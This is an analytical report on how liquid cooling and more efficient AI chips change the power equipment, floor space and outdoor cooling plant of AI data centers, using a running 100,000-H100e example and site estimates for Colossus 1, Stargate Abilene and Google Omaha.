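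Liquid cooling loses much of its advantage if the operator uses chillers to cool the water. A site that uses dry coolers for most of the year and chillers only in heat waves may have an excellent annual PUE, but its substation must still be able to power the chillers when they run. Liquid-to-air units don't reduce the site's need for refrigeration either.

Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100* has 3.8 MW of IT power in a mix of air-cooled and liquid-cooled racks. Its annual PUE varies with climate and is 1.16 to 1.18 in San Francisco and 1.21 to 1.23 in Dallas. These annual averages don't show how much power the cooling draws in the hottest hour.

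Liquid cooling alone therefore doesn't justify choosing the lower figure. Epoch AI's default PUE values of 1.2 and 1.4 depend on the type of operator. One estimate it consulted, from SemiAnalysis, is a PUE of 1.35 for a typical rented data center with either H100 or GB200 chips, although H100 servers are usually air-cooled and GB200 racks are not.

### Power per H100e at real sites

Epoch AI publishes the IT power and computing capacity of individual sites, and the ratio of the two can be compared with the data sheets. Lake Mariner, at a former coal plant in New York State, probably serves Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* listed it at 42 MW and 59,000 H100e in August 2026, and *AI data centers updates* raised the figures to 210 MW and 293,000 H100e at the end of October. The other rows draw on Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, about a site in Utah, and *Google Omaha*.

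| Site | Chips, as Epoch AI estimates | IT power | Computing capacity | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, October 2026 | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 H100e | 0.72 kW |
| Eagle Mountain | Nvidia B300 | 133 MW | 151,000 H100e | 0.88 kW |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | four types of Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 1.19 kW |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | not fully specified | 395 MW | 904,000 H100e | 0.44 kW |

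These ratios mostly restate the inputs of the running example, so they do little to confirm it. At Eagle Mountain, Epoch AI estimated power partly from its cooling model, assumed that Meta had installed B300 chips, and calculated the computing from the two. The result, 0.88 kW, matches the figure for a 140 kW GB300 rack in the table of generations. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* and *Meta Temple* describe sites in Ohio and Texas with the same assumed chip, and their ratios are also 0.88 kW.

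At Google's Omaha site, how much computing a building gets from the same power depends heavily on its chips. Epoch AI assigns each building 79 MW of IT power. It credits the first, opened in 2024, with 40,000 H100e and the third, opened around June 2026, with 111,000. For a fifth, expected in July 2028, it projects 401,000, ten times as much computing as the first. The fifth building would need 0.20 kW per H100e, less than even the most favourable reading of Nvidia's figures for Vera Rubin. The projection therefore relies on chips considerably more efficient than today's, and Google had not begun to construct the building.

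Revisions to the database show the same weakness. The July 2026 version of Epoch AI's entry *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* projected 520,000 H100e for the site's last building, and the August version projected 234,000, both at 168 MW. On November 6, Epoch AI revised its list of the chips at Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, and cut its estimate for the site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Its estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

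The power figures have better support, because Epoch AI had a permit describing the cooling towers at Omaha, and it had company announcements for Lake Mariner. Properly testing watts per H100e would require a site whose operator has disclosed both the power and the number and type of chips.

### What sets a substation's area

Halving a site's power does not halve the size of its substation. In the usual outdoor design, open air insulates the bare conductors. A higher voltage can jump a wider gap, so a 345,000-volt substation needs roughly twice the spacing of a 138,000-volt one. The voltage often depends on which transmission lines pass nearby. Each incoming line and transformer also needs its own circuit breakers and switches, and the site needs access roads and a control building regardless of its power.

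Transformers come in whole units, usually with at least one spare. Counting one spare and assuming each transformer can supply 60 MW, the H100 cluster needs five at a peak PUE of 1.4 and four at 1.2. The GB200 cluster needs three at either PUE, so an observer could not tell from the number of transformers whether liquid cooling had reduced its overhead. With 120 MW transformers, again with a spare, the H100 cluster at 203 MW would need three and the GB200 cluster at 99 MW would need two. A transformer with twice the rating looks larger from above but takes up less than twice the ground.

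The type of insulation can change a substation's area more than efficient chips do. Gas-insulated switchgear encloses the conductors in sealed metal pipes, typically filled with sulphur hexafluoride, a gas that resists sparks much better than air. It can fit into about a tenth to a fifth of the ground that open-air switchgear needs, although the transformers stay the same size. It costs more, so operators mainly choose it where land is scarce or the equipment has to go indoors. Where a building covers the substation, as is common in China, an observer sees a roof and perhaps some cables, and may be unable to count the transformers.

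Operators also size substations for more than the current load. The data centers that Epoch AI tracks typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, but the substation must be able to supply all of it. On a campus that opens in stages, the substation may be large enough for the whole campus when only the first building is open.

### Why operators keep the megawatts

An operator with efficient chips can build a smaller substation or run more computing from one of the same size. The second option is usually more attractive because grid connections are scarce. Song and colleagues estimate that a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the work on the power grid takes 5 to 10 years. Average waiting times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, and grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Canadian province of Alberta have paused new applications.

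A company that secured 203 MW for 100,000 H100 chips could therefore replace them with newer ones without changing its grid connection, and its substation would look the same in every image. At the same peak PUE of 1.4, the site could hold about 176,000 H100e of GB200 racks or 358,000 H100e of Vera Rubin racks.

The largest sites are also still growing in power. Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* lists a New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW of IT power, and projects 1,925 MW for 2028. The running example with GB200 racks would need one twelfth of the 1,037 MW.

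### Generators, batteries and turbines

The number of backup generators also depends on facility power. If the operator backs up the whole site with 3 MW units, a common size, the H100 cluster at 203 MW needs 68, not counting spares, and the GB200 cluster at 99 MW needs 33. Fitting the same servers into a quarter of the racks doesn't change the number of generators, though the building may have less wall to place them along.

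Having few backup generators is weak evidence that a site is small. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity often matches peak power but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Some AI work can stop during a power cut and resume later, so an operator may back up only part of the load.

Batteries may become more visible because a cluster's power draw can rise and fall within seconds during training, when thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then wait together while they exchange results. Song and colleagues report that Alberta's grid operator limits changes in load to 10 MW a minute, and Denmark's to 60.

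Suppose a pause in training cuts a cluster's draw by 50 MW at once. Under the Alberta limit, the draw from the grid has to fall gradually over five minutes. A battery would have to absorb the difference, which starts at 50 MW, falls to zero and totals about 2 megawatt-hours. One battery the size of a shipping container can store that much. But if it holds 5 megawatt-hours and takes two hours to charge, it accepts only 2.5 MW, so the site would need 20 of them to absorb the initial 50 MW. Batteries built for faster charging would reduce the number.

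From above, such containers can look like chillers or generators, and an operator may not need them outdoors. Vertiv, an equipment maker, recommends handling surges with control systems and with buffers in the power and cooling equipment. Its reference design for GB200 racks gives each 1,152 kW group an uninterruptible power supply rated at 1,700 kilovolt-amperes. Operators can also keep the draw steady by having waiting chips do useless calculations, which wastes electricity but adds nothing visible in the image. The size of the swings depends on how much power changes at the same moment, so spreading the same servers over more racks would not reduce them.

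Gas turbines add the most equipment, and the shortage of grid connections is a major reason to install them. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes or more, roughly 10 MW, to bring generation on site or nearby, according to Song and colleagues. The US operator PJM plans a faster route for customers who bring their own power plants. The energy company Williams is building a gas-fired plant next to Eagle Mountain. An operator that relies on turbines needs spare units for breakdowns, and turbines produce less in hot weather, when cooling needs the most power. The turbines' total rating can therefore be well above what the data center draws.

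Epoch AI expects almost every site to connect to the grid eventually, so turbines usually add to the substation instead of replacing it. The largest proposals may be exceptions. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) describes campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply. These campuses would have transformers but no incoming transmission line. Other developers plan to combine grid power with smaller on-site plants. Uptime Institute has identified more than 350 announced projects above 100 MW and expects only a quarter of their planned power to come into use, so many of the proposed power plants may never appear in an image.

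## How much floor does a given amount of computing need?

Providing 100,000 H100e takes 12,500 DGX H100 servers, which fill 3,125 racks at four servers per rack, or 12,500 racks at one per rack. The same capacity fits in 550 GB200 NVL72 racks. Without aisles, those 550 racks would cover about 350 square metres, less than a basketball court. A building for them needs roughly 50 to 100 times as much floor, because most of the space goes to network racks, aisles, and rooms for power and cooling equipment.

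### Fewer racks

The number of racks depends on both the efficiency of the chips and rack power density:

number of racks = power of all the servers ÷ power per rack

Moving from the DGX H100 to the NVL72 cuts server power from 127.5 to 72.6 MW, a factor of 1.76, and raises power per rack from 40.8 to 132 kW, a factor of 3.24. The two factors multiply to 5.7, so the number of racks falls from 3,125 to 550. For an operator who had only one server in each rack, the number would fall by a factor of 23, with a factor of 12.9 from denser racks and the same 1.76 from the chips.

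Part of the reduction doesn't require liquid cooling. In Nvidia's four-server layout, about 1,380 racks of the air-cooled DGX B300 would provide 100,000 H100e.

The number of racks needed falls from 550 with the GB200 to 158 with Vera Rubin, and more efficient chips account for more of that drop than denser racks do. If each Vera Rubin rack draws 227 kW, total rack power falls by a factor of 2.0, while power per rack rises by a factor of 1.7.

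### From racks to data halls

Equipment makers publish reference designs, complete layouts that builders can copy or adapt. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 109* places 48 GB200 racks in a data hall of 510 square metres. That is 10.6 square metres for each GPU rack, though the rack itself covers only 0.64 square metres. The hall also holds 48 network racks, the CDUs, and six "fan walls", which cool the air with chilled water. The racks stand in pairs of rows, and each pair shares a hot aisle 1.8 metres wide that collects warm air from the backs of the racks.

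Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* has similar proportions. Its 48 GPU racks need 48 support racks for networking and storage, and 12 more for cables. The support and cable racks are wider and deeper than an NVL72, at 0.96 square metres each, so together they cover nearly twice as much floor as the GPU racks.

The 550 GPU racks need about 5,800 square metres of data hall, at 10.6 square metres each. For the H100 cluster, the closest comparison is a room in Schneider Electric's Reference Design 100. It has 24 racks of 40 kW modelled on Nvidia's DGX clusters, six network racks, and 80 ordinary racks of 12 kW, and averages 3.8 square metres per rack. With one network rack for every four GPU racks, the H100 cluster has about 3,900 racks and needs 15,000 square metres at that average. The true figure is probably higher, because the hot aisle for the 40 kW racks is 2.4 metres wide,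 twice the width of the aisle for ordinary racks.

The data hall therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2.5, although the number of GPU racks falls by a factor of 5.7. The GB200 layout has as many network racks as GPU racks, and it allows more space for each rack.

Support racks may take an even larger share of the floor with Vera Rubin. GIGABYTE's standard unit has 12 management racks for every eight GPU racks. At that ratio, a cluster with 158 GPU racks would have 395 racks in all and need about 2,100 square metres, if each rack took as much space as in the GB200 design. Schneider Electric's newer layout groups GPU racks around shared network, storage and support racks, according to ITdaily's *Schneider Electric showcases reference blueprints for Vera Rubin AI racks*. This keeps the GPU racks close together, but the other racks still take up floor space.

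A conventional hall is much less dense than the GB200 hall, which has 14,500 watts per square metre. Vantage Data Centers, which leases space to other companies, advertises a standard module at 300 watts per gross square foot, or about 3,200 watts per square metre. At that density, the H100 cluster's 145 MW would need 45,000 square metres, close to the 47,000 that 12,500 racks with one server each would take up at 3.8 square metres per rack.

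### The rest of the building

Schneider Electric's GB200 design has a total area of 3,500 square metres, of which the data hall takes up 15%. The design needs electrical equipment for considerably more than its 7.4 MW of IT power. Four separate supply lines, each with 3 MW of battery-backed power, serve the racks, so that three can carry the load if one fails. Two more lines power the cooling, and a tank of about 57,000 litres keeps water circulating for five minutes while the cooling restarts after a power cut. Builders also put batteries and duplicate supplies behind separate fire-resistant walls, which requires more corridors.

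Most of this equipment scales with a cluster's power, not its number of racks. The table below assumes that both clusters need about 410 square metres per megawatt outside the data hall, the same as Schneider Electric's GB200 design.

| 100,000 H100e | DGX H100, four per rack | GB200 NVL72 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU racks | 3,125 | 550 | 5.7-fold |
| All racks | 3,900 | 1,100 | 3.6-fold |
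| Data hall | 15,000 m² | 5,800 m² | 2.5-fold |
| Overall space | 74,000 m² | 40,000 m² | 1.9-fold |
| IT power | 145 MW | 83 MW | 1.75-fold |

The overall space shrinks by only slightly more than the power does. If power stayed at 145 MW and only the data hall became as dense as the GB200 hall, the overall space would fall by about 6%. Even if the racks took up no floor, the GB200 design's overall space would fall by only 15%.

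These results depend on what "overall space" includes. Schneider Electric does not define the term, which may cover outdoor generators and chillers. The space needed per megawatt also varies between designs. Reference Design 100, with 3.8 MW of IT power, has about 650 square metres per megawatt outside its data halls. At that rate, the H100 cluster would need 109,000 square metres, and the reduction would be 2.7-fold. The GB200 design has nearly twice the power, so some of its advantage may come from larger equipment and shared corridors rather than denser racks.

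This kind of ambiguity is common. APC, a Schneider Electric brand, calls the use of a single figure for watts per square metre "an unfortunate practice" because people don't define which area and which power they count. Vantage's conventional module appears denser than the whole GB200 design, at 3,200 watts per square metre against 2,100, but Vantage's figure leaves out much of the building, including the air conditioners, which are outside the module.

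### Two real sites

Epoch AI has measured several campuses by tracing the cleared land in free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites and checking the results against plans and public reports. It cites the architecture firm Gresham Smith's figure of 785,000 square feet (0.073 square kilometres) for the main building of Colossus 1 in Memphis. A blueprint for one building at Stargate Abilene gives 484,960 square feet, so the eight buildings there cover 0.36 square kilometres.

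IT power at Colossus 1 has more than doubled in the same building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts it at 139 MW in September 2024, 278 MW in February 2025 and 340 MW in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW for Abilene in November 2026, or 103 MW for each of the eight buildings if they share it equally.

| Site and date | IT power | Main buildings | Whole site | Watts per m² of building | Watts per m² of site |
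|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 139 MW | 0.073 km² | – | 1,900 | – |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 278 MW | 0.073 km² | – | 3,800 | – |
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | 340 MW | 0.073 km² | 0.39 km² | 4,700 | 870 |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 824 MW | 0.36 km² | 3.5 km² | 2,300 | 240 |

The table gives no site density for the earlier dates at Colossus 1, because the measured site includes substations that xAI added later.

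Building density has not risen with rack density at these two sites. Abilene has newer chips in buildings designed for them, but half the IT power per square metre of Colossus 1, where most of the chips are from the H100's generation. The difference is too large to be explained by errors in the power estimates. Epoch AI estimates the facility power of one Abilene building at 147 MW, or 3,300 watts per square metre, from six sources that range from 139 to 190 MW. At 190 MW and the same ratio of facility to IT power, the building would have about 3,000 watts of IT power per square metre. Anthropic, which rents Colossus 1, has put the site's capacity at more than 300 MW, or at least 4,100 watts per square metre.

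Colossus 1 also needs less floor than Abilene for the same computing. In 2026 its building had 0.26 square metres per H100e, compared with 0.35 at Abilene. Abilene's chips need about a third less power per H100e, but the lower power density of its buildings more than offsets this.

In September 2024 Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in 73,000 square metres, close to the 74,000 estimated above for an H100 cluster. The match is a coincidence, because five months later the same building held 200,000 H100e. xAI reached that total with H100 and H200 chips, which are from the same generation, so the density doubled because the building filled up. An analyst who assumed the building was full in September would have underestimated its capacity by half.

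The 30,000 B200 GPUs that xAI added in 2025 provide 28% of the site's computing. They would fill about 420 NVL72 racks, which would need 4,400 square metres, or 6% of the building's floor, at the density of Schneider Electric's hall.

Abilene is a better test of the GB200 estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building, a figure the developer Crusoe disclosed. These would fill 694 NVL72 racks and need about 7,400 square metres of data hall, or 16% of the building, close to the 15% in Schneider Electric's design. The cluster of 100,000 H100e would take up about four fifths of one building, or 36,000 square metres, compared with 40,000 in the design.

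At the density of Colossus 1 in 2026, the GB200 cluster would need only 18,000 square metres of floor. A Vera Rubin cluster drawing 41 MW would need 9,000 square metres at that density, or 18,000 at Abilene's. The compact cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten describe draws 5,000 watts per square metre, which makes it slightly denser than Colossus 1 and more than twice as dense as Abilene.

### Stacked floors and separate buildings

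A data center's roof may be smaller than its total floor area. If the building has two equal floors, the roof is half that area. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data centers as two-storey buildings with about 140 kW per rack and 1,360 kW per row. Microsoft chose two floors to shorten the connections between racks. Racks at the Wisconsin site connect to those above and below them as well as to their neighbours, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025).

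An operator can also move equipment into another building. At the Wisconsin site, storage and general-purpose computers are in a separate air-cooled building, and the water cooling plant is in a third, according to the engineer Glenn Lockwood. Measuring only the GPU building would give a much higher density than measuring all three.

### Old buildings and heavy racks

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory. xAI began work there in late April 2024 and had 100,000 H100e by early September. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, xAI has since taken over another existing building, a former warehouse of about 75,000 square metres in Southaven, Mississippi. Such buildings were designed for other uses, so an observer can infer little about the racks inside from their shape and size.

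Weight is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. In Schneider Electric's hall, 48 racks of 1.4 tonnes each average about 130 kilograms per square metre over the whole room, not counting other equipment. The harder problem is the load directly under each rack and along the route from the loading dock. Vantage says its modules can support racks of 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) or more, so some conventional halls can already take an NVL72. A factory or warehouse with a thick concrete slab on the ground is also a good candidate. Raised floors and the upper storeys of older buildings are more likely to need reinforcement.

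Liquid cooling also needs pipes to every row of racks, whereas an air-cooled hall may have them only at the air conditioners along its walls. In Schneider Electric's GB200 design, the water warms by 10 degrees as it removes 87% of the heat from the GPU racks. Cooling 48 racks this way takes about 130 litres of water a second. The design also includes a duplicate set of pipes, so that repairs don't stop the cooling.

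Operators can avoid some of this work. Carlini and Torell (2024), in *AI Reference Designs to Enable Adoption*, compare three ways to add an AI cluster of about 1 MW to an existing data center:

- Air-cooled racks of up to 40 kW need no new pipes but take up the most floor.
- Liquid-cooled racks of up to 73 kW can release their heat into the room, where the existing air conditioners remove it.
- The same 73 kW racks can connect to the building's chilled-water pipes, which takes the least floor.

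In Schneider Electric's plans, each of the three clusters fits into a room of 415 square metres beside 80 ordinary racks, although the air-cooled cluster has 30 racks and the liquid-cooled clusters have 16.

The electrical supply usually sets a tighter limit than the floor. Suppose an operator installs NVL72 racks in a conventional hall of 1,000 square metres, built for 3.2 MW. In Schneider Electric's design, each GPU rack and its network rack together draw 154 kW, so the hall could power about 21 pairs. These would need only 220 square metres, so the operator would have to leave more than three quarters of the floor empty or bring in more power. The building would look the same from above either way, though a larger supply would add equipment outside.

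DataCentreNews UK is more pessimistic about older data centers, reporting that their power systems, air cooling and racks are all inadequate for NVL72 clusters, which use up to 142 kW per rack. Its article draws on a report by Schneider Electric, which sells the replacement equipment. Colossus 1 shows that an old building can work if the owner replaces nearly everything inside it and adds new equipment outside.

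### Why campuses grow while racks shrink

Companies have used denser racks and more efficient chips mainly to add computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e and 139 MW of IT power. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest site by computing, Colossus 2, at 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW. Computing had grown 11-fold and power nearly 7-fold, so more efficient chips offset only a small part of the growth in computing.

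Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is growing in the same way. Jain's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center* describes the original plan as up to nine buildings with more than 4 million square feet of floor and an initial 2 gigawatts (GW). Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* announces an expansion to nearly 10 million square feet and 5 GW of IT capacity. Power and floor area both grow by a factor of about 2.5, so density stays at roughly 5,400 watts per square metre. If the original 2 GW included cooling and electrical losses, the new plan has somewhat more IT power per square metre.

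Hyperion's site covers 11 square kilometres by Epoch AI's measurement, while the original plan's floor area is only 0.37 square kilometres. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW of IT power for early 2028, which would average 150 watts per square metre of the site. People working on or around the project told Fortune (2026) that Meta has also acquired land to the west, and the magazine's reporter saw work under way there.

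Other large campuses have similar proportions. The buildings cover 10% of the site at Abilene and 19% at Colossus 1. By Lockwood's figures, Microsoft's Wisconsin site has 1.2 million square feet of floor on 315 acres, so its buildings cover at most 9% of the land, and less if they have more than one storey. The rest of a campus holds substations, cooling equipment, roads, sometimes a power plant, and land for later buildings. A company may also sell or lease spare land. After OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft partnered with Crusoe on an adjacent 900 MW site.

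Saving floor space seldom saves the owner much money. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking. The remaining $12 billion covers the building, land, power and cooling equipment, and construction. For the 83 MW GB200 cluster, these non-computing items come to about $1 billion of the $3.2 billion total, and the building shell is only part of that $1 billion.

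All the GPU racks at Abilene would cover about 3,600 square metres, a thousandth of the site. If Crusoe halved the area of the data halls around them, it would free less than 1% of the land.

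## Does liquid cooling shrink the cooling plant outside?

Liquid cooling shrinks the outdoor plant only slightly, because it makes heat easier to carry out of the building but doesn't reduce the amount the site must release. If the cluster of 100,000 H100e with GB200 racks turned 83 MW of IT power into heat and the cooling plant removed only 82 MW, the remaining megawatt would warm the air in a hall of 10,000 cubic metres by one degree every 12 seconds.

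Cooling equipment also turns the electricity it uses into heat, and liquid cooling does reduce this heat. Zhang and colleagues simulated both methods with weather data from 57 cities and found that liquid cooling used 25 to 56% less cooling energy at typical temperatures. If cooling added 12 MW of heat to the 83 MW, halving that addition would lower the total by about 6%.

The size of the outdoor plant depends mainly on how much heat it releases, the temperature of the water that carries the heat outside, and the kind of equipment the operator buys.

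### How the outdoor equipment works

In an air-cooled chiller, a refrigerant boils at low pressure and takes heat from the building's water. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it much hotter than the outside air. The vapour flows through finned coils, where it condenses as fans blow outside air over them, and a valve lowers its pressure so that the cycle can start again. The compressor lets the chiller supply water colder than the outside air, but it also adds heat, so a chiller that uses one unit of electricity to move three units of heat has to release four units of heat outside.

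YORK's *YDAM Air-cooled Magnetic Bearing Centrifugal Chiller*, designed for dense data centers, delivers 3.5 MW of cooling on 450 square feet (42 square metres), or 12 square metres per megawatt, and uses no water. Its electricity use depends on the weather. On a hot afternoon, a chiller may need roughly one third as much power as the IT equipment. Over a year, a related YORK model uses 7 to 14% as much, according to Johnson Controls' *One design, any location*.

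Some chillers have a second set of coils for free cooling, which cools the water with outside air while the compressors are off. Vertiv's *CoolLoop Trim Cooler* is one. Its largest model is 16 metres long and provides 3.1 MW of cooling. It takes up 12 or 15 square metres per megawatt, depending on which of two unlabelled dimensions is the width.

A dry cooler has only the free-cooling part. Pumps send warm water through finned tubes, fans pull air past the fins, and the cooled water returns to the building. EVAPCO's *eco-Air Series APEX* describes a unit 12.5 metres long that releases 3.37 MW of heat when the air is at 35 °C, cooling water from 46.1 to 40.6 °C. The width is again unclear from the drawing, so the unit takes up either 13 or 16 square metres per megawatt. The fans draw up to 165 kW, about 5% of the heat the unit releases, and the unit consumes no water.

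A cooling tower can be much smaller because evaporation absorbs a lot of heat. In an open tower, warm water trickles through a stream of air and some of it evaporates. In a closed-circuit tower, the warm water stays inside coils, and pumps spray separate water over them. Both can cool water to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In air at 35 °C and 30% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 22 °C.

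The fan openings on Google's cooling towers in Omaha cover only about 1.6 square metres per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the towers' capacity. A square drawn tightly around each fan would cover about 2 square metres per megawatt. Smaller towers may need more room per megawatt. Supermicro's *Water Cooling Tower* lists a closed-circuit module that covers 8.4 square metres, in systems that start at 1 MW. If one module handles 1 MW, it takes up 8.4 square metres per megawatt.

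Cooling towers save space but consume water. Evaporating one litre absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a tower that released all its heat this way would evaporate 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Zhang and colleagues calculate 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, with a median of 1.21. Consumption is low in cold places, where the air carries off much of the heat without evaporation, and highest in hot, dry ones. At the median, cooling 83 MW of IT load all year would consume about 880 million litres.

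Hybrid units are dry coolers that use water only in hot weather. Güntner's *High Density Adiabatic Dry Cooler* passes air through pads, which it wets only when the outside temperature or the load rises above a set point. Evaporation then cools the air before it reaches the coils. Supermicro's *Dry Cooler* does the same with a spray, so it is a hybrid despite its name. Its module covers 30 square metres, again in systems from 1 MW up, which suggests at most 30 square metres per megawatt. Güntner lists capacities of 590 to 3,370 kW, so its largest unit matches the capacity of EVAPCO's dry cooler.

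A hybrid cooler's water savings depend on when it switches from dry to wet operation. Zhang and colleagues varied the outdoor temperature at which a closed-circuit tower starts its spray. Raising that temperature from 1 to 20 °C cut median water use by 70%, and raising it to 30 °C cut water use by 98%. EVAPCO reports that longer dry operation cut annual water use by 60% at one of its hybrid projects.

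### Equipment for 83 MW

The table applies these specifications to the GB200 cluster. It counts only the 83 MW of IT heat and leaves out spare units and the gaps between machines.

| Equipment | Ground per MW | Units for 83 MW | Total ground | Water use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller (YORK) | 12 m² | 24 | 1,000 m² | none |
| Chiller with free cooling (Vertiv) | 12–15 m² | 27 | 1,000–1,300 m² | none |
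| Dry cooler (EVAPCO) | 13–16 m² | 25 | 1,100–1,300 m² | none |
| Hybrid (Supermicro) | up to 30 m² | up to 83 | up to 2,500 m² | in hot weather |
| Cooling tower (fans as at Omaha) | about 2 m² | 6 fans | about 180 m² | 0.38–2.63 litres per kWh |

Replacing chillers with dry coolers saves almost no land. A chiller's coils are hotter than a dry cooler's, so each square metre of coil releases more heat, but the chiller also has to release heat from its compressors, which take up space themselves. The switch does save electricity. On a hot afternoon, the chillers would draw about 28 MW, while the dry coolers' fans would draw 4 MW.

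More efficient chips make a larger difference. The H100 cluster, with 145 MW of IT power, would need 42 of the YORK chillers to do the same computing as the GB200 cluster, which needs 24. A Vera Rubin cluster at 41 MW would need 12 chillers, or 13 dry coolers if dry coolers could handle all its heat. Packing the same servers into fewer racks would not change these numbers.

Chillers or dry coolers for the GB200 cluster would cover 2,000 to 2,600 square metres, assuming the gaps between them take up as much ground as the machines. That is 5 to 7% of the cluster's estimated floor space of 40,000 square metres. But there would be about two dozen similar machines standing in the open, each at least as long as a shipping container. A cooling tower plant of the same capacity could have as few as six large fans. Switching from towers to dry coolers to save water makes the plant several times larger.

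Many new sites are avoiding evaporative cooling. Epoch AI reports that at least six of the seven Stargate sites in the United States will use closed-loop systems that evaporate no water, partly in response to public concern. That concern has some basis locally. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons (about 1.3 billion litres) of water in 2021, which Zhang and colleagues put at 29% of the city's consumption.

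### What hotter water changes

A radiator releases heat roughly in proportion to the temperature gap between the water entering it and the outside air:

heat released ≈ a constant for the unit × (incoming water temperature − air temperature)

For EVAPCO's unit the gap is 11 degrees, so each degree accounts for about 0.3 MW of the heat it releases. This holds only while fan and pump speeds stay constant. Running the fans faster releases more heat, but fan power rises by a larger percentage than the heat released. EVAPCO's strongest version releases 12% more heat than the weakest version of the same size and uses 49% more fan power.

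If the racks accept coolant at 45 °C, EVAPCO's dry cooler could cool them without a compressor on a 35 °C day. The CDU needs the building's water to be a few degrees colder than the rack's coolant. Vertiv pairs 40 °C water with cold plates at 45 °C, and the dry cooler supplies water at 40.6 °C on a day that hot. For the running example, 25 units would be enough.

In a cool climate the same racks need fewer units. On a 28 °C day, which is hot for San Francisco, the gap grows to 18 degrees and each unit releases about 5.5 MW, so 16 units would be enough. If the operator supplied water at 30 °C instead, the gap would fall to between 7 and 8 degrees and the plant would need nearly 40 units. Hotter coolant can therefore cut the number of dry coolers by more than half for the same heat and weather.

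A hot climate can rule out dry coolers, because a dry cooler, however large, cannot cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air. On a 45 °C afternoon in Abu Dhabi, it could not supply the 40 °C water that the racks need. The operator could add chillers, evaporate water or use chips that tolerate hotter coolant. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a site in Abu Dhabi with dry coolers would need coolant at 50 °C to do without chillers for 99.5% of the year. With evaporation, 34 °C would be enough, but fresh water is scarce there.

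Abu Dhabi was the most demanding of the 57 cities studied. When results were averaged by climate zone, dry coolers met the 99.5% standard in every zone with coolant at 49 °C, and evaporative systems did so at 33 °C. At 45 °C, dry coolers alone would meet it across 77% of the world's land. That land includes deserts and tundra where few people build data centers, so the share of data center sites that could operate without chillers may differ.

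Half a percent of a year is about 44 hours, and Zhang and colleagues used typical weather years, which don't include the worst heat wave a building will face. An operator must either have a way to cool the racks during those hours or slow them down, so a plant that rarely uses its chillers may still need nearly as many of them.

Hotter coolant also makes the chips draw more power, because more current leaks through warmer transistors. Zhang and colleagues took measurements on one liquid-cooled GPU server and derived an increase in server power of about 0.28% per degree. Raising the coolant from 30 to 45 °C would add about 3 MW to the 83 MW. That is much less than the chillers draw on a hot afternoon, but the servers use the extra power all year.

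In a cool city, hotter coolant may not be worth the extra energy it uses. With evaporative cooling, Zhang and colleagues found that total energy use was lowest at a coolant temperature of 21 °C in San Francisco and 31 °C in Hong Kong. An operator who wants a small outdoor plant would therefore choose hotter coolant than one who wants the lowest electricity bill. Newer cold plates may reduce this trade-off, but the measurements predate Nvidia's Rubin chips, and nobody has yet shown that the power draw of those chips stays constant at 45 °C.

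### Why liquid-cooled sites still buy chillers

In January 2026 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's next racks would accept water at 45 °C and that "no water chillers are necessary". Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) disputes that data centers can do without them. Nvidia had earlier made the more cautious claim that warmer water reduces or eliminates the need for chillers "in a wide range of climates".

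One reason is that liquid doesn't carry all the heat. In the GB200 cluster, the 550 GPU racks pass about 63 MW to their coolant. The other 20 MW comes from the air-cooled parts of those racks and from network and other equipment. Cooling the air in a data hall usually requires much colder water than the cold plates do. Nineteen dry coolers and six chillers could handle the two loads separately, for a total of 25 machines, the same number as with dry coolers alone. A cluster of fully liquid-cooled Vera Rubin racks would need fewer chillers, but its storage and management racks might still use air.

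Cooling equipment makers are designing for this mix. Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design* has air-cooled chillers on two loops, one supplying water at 22 °C and the other at 32 °C. Trane says giving the liquid-cooled racks their own warmer loop improves the cooling system by 14% and frees 35 MW for other use. In February 2026, Data Center Frontier's *Cooling's New Reality* reported new chillers for AI sites from Carrier and Modine. These companies have an interest in selling chillers, and Nvidia has one in promising customers that its racks are cheap to cool.

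Chillers also protect an operator if future tenants or hardware need colder water. A building may last for several generations of chips, and one designed only for 40 °C water could not easily go back to air-cooled servers. Vertiv sells its free-cooling chiller partly on this flexibility, with supply temperatures from about 20 °C for ordinary servers to 40 °C for AI racks.

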